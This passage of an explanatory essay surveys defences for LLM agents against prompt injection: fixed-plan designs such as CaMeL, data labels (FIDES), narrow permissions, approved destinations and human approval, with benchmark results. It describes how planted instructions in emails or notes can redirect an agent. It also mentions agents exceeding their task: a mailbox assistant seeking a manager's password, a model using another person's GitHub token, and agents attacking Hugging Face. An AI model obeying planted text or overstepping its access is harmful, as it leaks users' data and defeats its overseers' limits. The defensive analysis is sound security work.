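Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so instructions planted in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker.

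CaMeL turns the request into a program and keeps track of where each value came from. For the trip to Leeds, it would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. The program finds the week's messages about Leeds, extracts the starting time, searches for trains that arrive before then, writes a travel plan and sends it to Priya.
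2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the messages and stores them in a variable. They include the stranger's message, but the privileged model never sees it.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns a starting time. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of a time and records that it came from the emails.
4. The interpreter searches for trains, and the quarantined model writes the travel plan from the results.
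5. Before sending the plan, the interpreter checks it and the recipient against security policies. Priya's address comes from the user's own contacts, so it counts as trusted. If it had come from an email, the interpreter could ask the user to approve it.

The stranger's instructions fail because no line of the program searches for the contract or writes to an outside address. The model that reads the instructions can't add such a line, even if they fool it. Training a model to resist planted text, by contrast, protects the user only when the model isn't fooled. CaMeL more closely resembles the standard remedy for SQL injection, because the user's request determines the commands and retrieved text can only fill in values.

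But those values can be false. If the stranger writes that the meeting has moved to eleven, the quarantined model may return eleven, which is a valid time, and Priya will arrive two hours late. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of an email with instructions to leave the summary empty.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between control flow and data flow. A fixed plan protects the control flow, meaning which actions can run and in what order, but not the data those actions use. If the plan has branches, false data can also lead the agent to take the wrong one.

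### What a fixed plan costs

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is a common test of such defences. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Researchers plant instructions in the data the agent will read, then measure how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

CaMeL's developers claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) reports a more mixed result. Without a defence, 198 of 629 attacks succeeded (31%), and the agent completed 68 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack (70%). With an adapted version of CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 tasks (30%). The original may do better, because Ma and Schmid were testing a rival system of their own and had changed CaMeL to fit their software.

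Most AgentDojo tasks can be done with a fixed plan. To pay a bill, for example, the agent reads a file and sends the money. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 new tasks that all do, and included helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

On these tasks CaMeL again let no attack through, but it didn't complete a single task with any of the four main models. Without a defence, the three commercial models completed 52–60%. The researchers designed the tasks so that a fixed plan would fail, which helps explain the zero. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, as CaMeL can do when a step is doubtful. Still, the result shows a real limit, because an assistant often can't know what to do next until it has read something.

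Some designs allow more flexibility. DRIFT starts with a plan but has a separate check that can approve later changes. With the three commercial models, it completed 30–37% of the new tasks. It let through about 1–3% of attacks, compared with 12–38% without a defence.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan stays fixed but has many branches, because the planner has to prepare for cookie notices, failed clicks and other surprises. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. At best, the system kept 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

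These designs give up some usefulness on purpose. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations as saying that their patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's record of where each value came from is a kind of label. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to computer-security research from the 1970s.

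Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES around two kinds of label. A confidentiality label can list who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label can list who may have written it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the software works out the labels for the result:

readers of the result = readers of x ∩ readers of y

writers of the result = writers of x ∪ writers of y

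For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one message and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. But anyone who wrote either message could have influenced the summary.

The software then enforces two rules. Consequential actions must depend only on trusted data, and data may go only to people its label allows to read it. An ordinary agent breaks the first rule if it reads a stranger's email and then tries to take a consequential action, because everything it writes after reading the email counts as untrusted.

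FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text in variables. Unlike CaMeL, it plans one step at a time. It can also send a quarantined model a question that allows only a few answers, such as whether any message requests a meeting. A yes or no carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an attacker's instructions. A policy can therefore allow the planner to act on the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

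Costa and colleagues tested their approach on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the total number of successful attacks, after they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75% | 37% | 59% |
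| Travel tasks completed | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking tasks completed | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with a weaker model, because o1 was better at using variables.

No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where the test's attacks could plant instructions. A company would have to label its own data without knowing where an attacker will plant them.

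Labels can also block harmless actions. The travel plan for Priya draws on four messages, one of which mentions a colleague's hospital appointment. If Priya wasn't a recipient of that message, a strict check would stop the plan, even though the model left the appointment out. It would also stop a plan that leaked the appointment, because a label records where information came from, not what the finished text contains.

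*SPA* (2026) measured the effect of adding label checks to an agent that already makes its plan before reading untrusted text. Without the checks, at most 0.4% of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed 53% of tasks. With them, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29% of tasks. The checks stopped about half of the runs, typically because the agent needed to put untrusted text into a sensitive tool call. Early planning had already prevented almost every attack in this test, so the checks prevented only a few more while greatly reducing the number of tasks completed.

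### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit what an agent can do, regardless of who or what is directing it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take. This problem arose when Opus 4.6 used someone else's GitHub token. If the mailbox assistant had been able to read only the past week's messages, it couldn't have found the manager's old password when the booking site rejected the user's login.

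One automatic method is a tool filter, in which a model reads the task before the agent starts and chooses the tools the agent will need. Results on AgentDojo differ. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated published results for 76 tasks and found that attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with a filter. With the filter, the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, about the same as without a defence (67.1%).

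*NOMOS* (2026) found a much larger drop in completed tasks. A tool filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to 11.8%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 79.2% to 58.3%. That drop was only ten runs out of 48, so the choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. On *AgentDyn*, where the need for a tool often became clear only later, a filter cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 53% to 8%.

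*NOMOS* proposes turning an organisation's written policies into rules that software checks before every tool call. In its test, no attacks succeeded with these rules in place, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell by 8.3 percentage points. Repeating the user's request or marking the untrusted text had little effect on harmless tasks, but attacks still succeeded about a third of the time, because neither defence limited what the agent could do if an attack fooled the model.

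Permissions can also change during a task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. Under this rule, the mailbox assistant could no longer search the user's private messages or send mail in her name after opening the stranger's email. This would prevent the theft, but the assistant also couldn't finish the travel plan without her help.

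### Approved destinations

A developer can restrict an agent to sending data only to a list of approved people or addresses. If Priya is on the list and the stranger isn't, the agent can send her the travel plan but can't send him the contract details. The user has to add each new contact, and the list doesn't stop the agent from sending Priya something she shouldn't see. An approved destination can also pass data on, as the Microsoft service did in EchoLeak.

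Ma and Schmid's system, SecureClaw, attaches the permitted destinations to the data. When it reads an invoice, the model receives a reference number and a short summary instead of the full document. The model can submit a request to send the invoice to an approver, but only a separate program, the executor, can replace the number with the real document and send it. The executor first checks that the request exactly matches the one that the policy software approved. If the recipient has changed since approval, it rejects the request.

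On AgentDojo, this system let through four of 629 attacks and completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 68 without a defence. The summary still reveals some private information to the model, and Ma and Schmid don't claim that the user wanted every action their policies allow.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) uses a similar approval that works once and only for the exact command that will run. In a test of 313 cases, attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system denied 11.1% of legitimate actions. Tying approval to an exact action prevents anyone from substituting a different action afterwards, but doesn't help if the approval policy is flawed or the person approving the action makes a mistake.

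### How carefully people check

Many of these designs leave doubtful cases to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

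These results should worry anyone who relies on confirmation, but they may exaggerate the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands but missed 116. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, which matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything.

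In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They seem to look at plans more closely than at single commands, although some of the rejections must be about quality rather than safety. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe.

It may therefore be better to ask the user for one important decision than for 50 small ones. CaMeL's fixed plan would make this easier. The user could approve a short list of steps before the mailbox assistant starts, and the assistant would ask her again only if something unusual came up, such as an unfamiliar recipient.

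### Whether prompt injection can be solved

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in separation between data and commands. He thinks developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly with safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and shouldn't use a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He is also wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection. He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which led to years of breaches before websites adopted better defaults.

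Developers have made similar statements. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models. According to an ITPro headline cited in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), OpenAI thinks the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its automatic mode reduces risk for most users but "does not eliminate risk". The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

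The CaMeL paper also says that prompt injection isn't fully solved, partly because users have to write and maintain the security policies. Its guarantee is compatible with David C's warning for the NCSC, which is about whether a model can be fooled, because CaMeL limits what a fooled model can make the system do. The narrow problem in which planted text determines the agent's actions therefore looks solvable for tasks that a planner can lay out in advance. Nobody has a comparable solution for false information or for open-ended tasks.

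Willison sees this kind of guarantee as CaMeL's main advantage over training and filters. He argues that blocking 99% of attacks isn't good enough in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. That standard is right for an assistant that could send out a company's secrets, but probably too strict for one that can only add calendar entries, because its rare failures are easy to undo.

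### Which measures help against which source of harm

The table compares the measures against planted text, a harmful user and an agent that exceeds its task.

| Measure | Planted text | Harmful user | Agent that exceeds its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a capability | Prevents attacks that need it | Helps if the user can't restore it | Limits what the agent can reach or change |
| Fixed plan | Blocks new actions, but not false values | Little help, because the plan follows the user's request | Blocks improvised steps, but not a bad plan |
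| Data labels | Block forbidden uses of data, but not false content | Help only if someone else sets the policy | Prevent some leaks and unauthorised actions |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage if someone else sets them | Limit the damage |
| Approved destinations | Block most theft by outsiders | Help if someone else controls the list | Block contact with unapproved people and systems |
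| Human confirmation | Helps if the person notices | No help if the harmful user is the one approving | Helps if the person notices |

Most of the measures protect well against planted text because they can treat the user's request as trusted and everything else as suspect. This doesn't work when the user means harm. In the GTG-1002 campaign, a fixed plan would have followed the attackers' instructions. An employer can restrict its staff's agents, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home can remove every restriction in the software around it. Filtering training data leaves such a user with a less knowledgeable model, and separated fetching preserves some refusals, but neither controls the model's tools.

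An agent that exceeds its task is easier to restrict, because it doesn't usually control its own permissions. With a fixed plan, the mailbox assistant would have stopped when the booking site rejected the login, because the plan would have had no step for finding another person's password. But the limits have to work even when an agent looks for ways around them, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.
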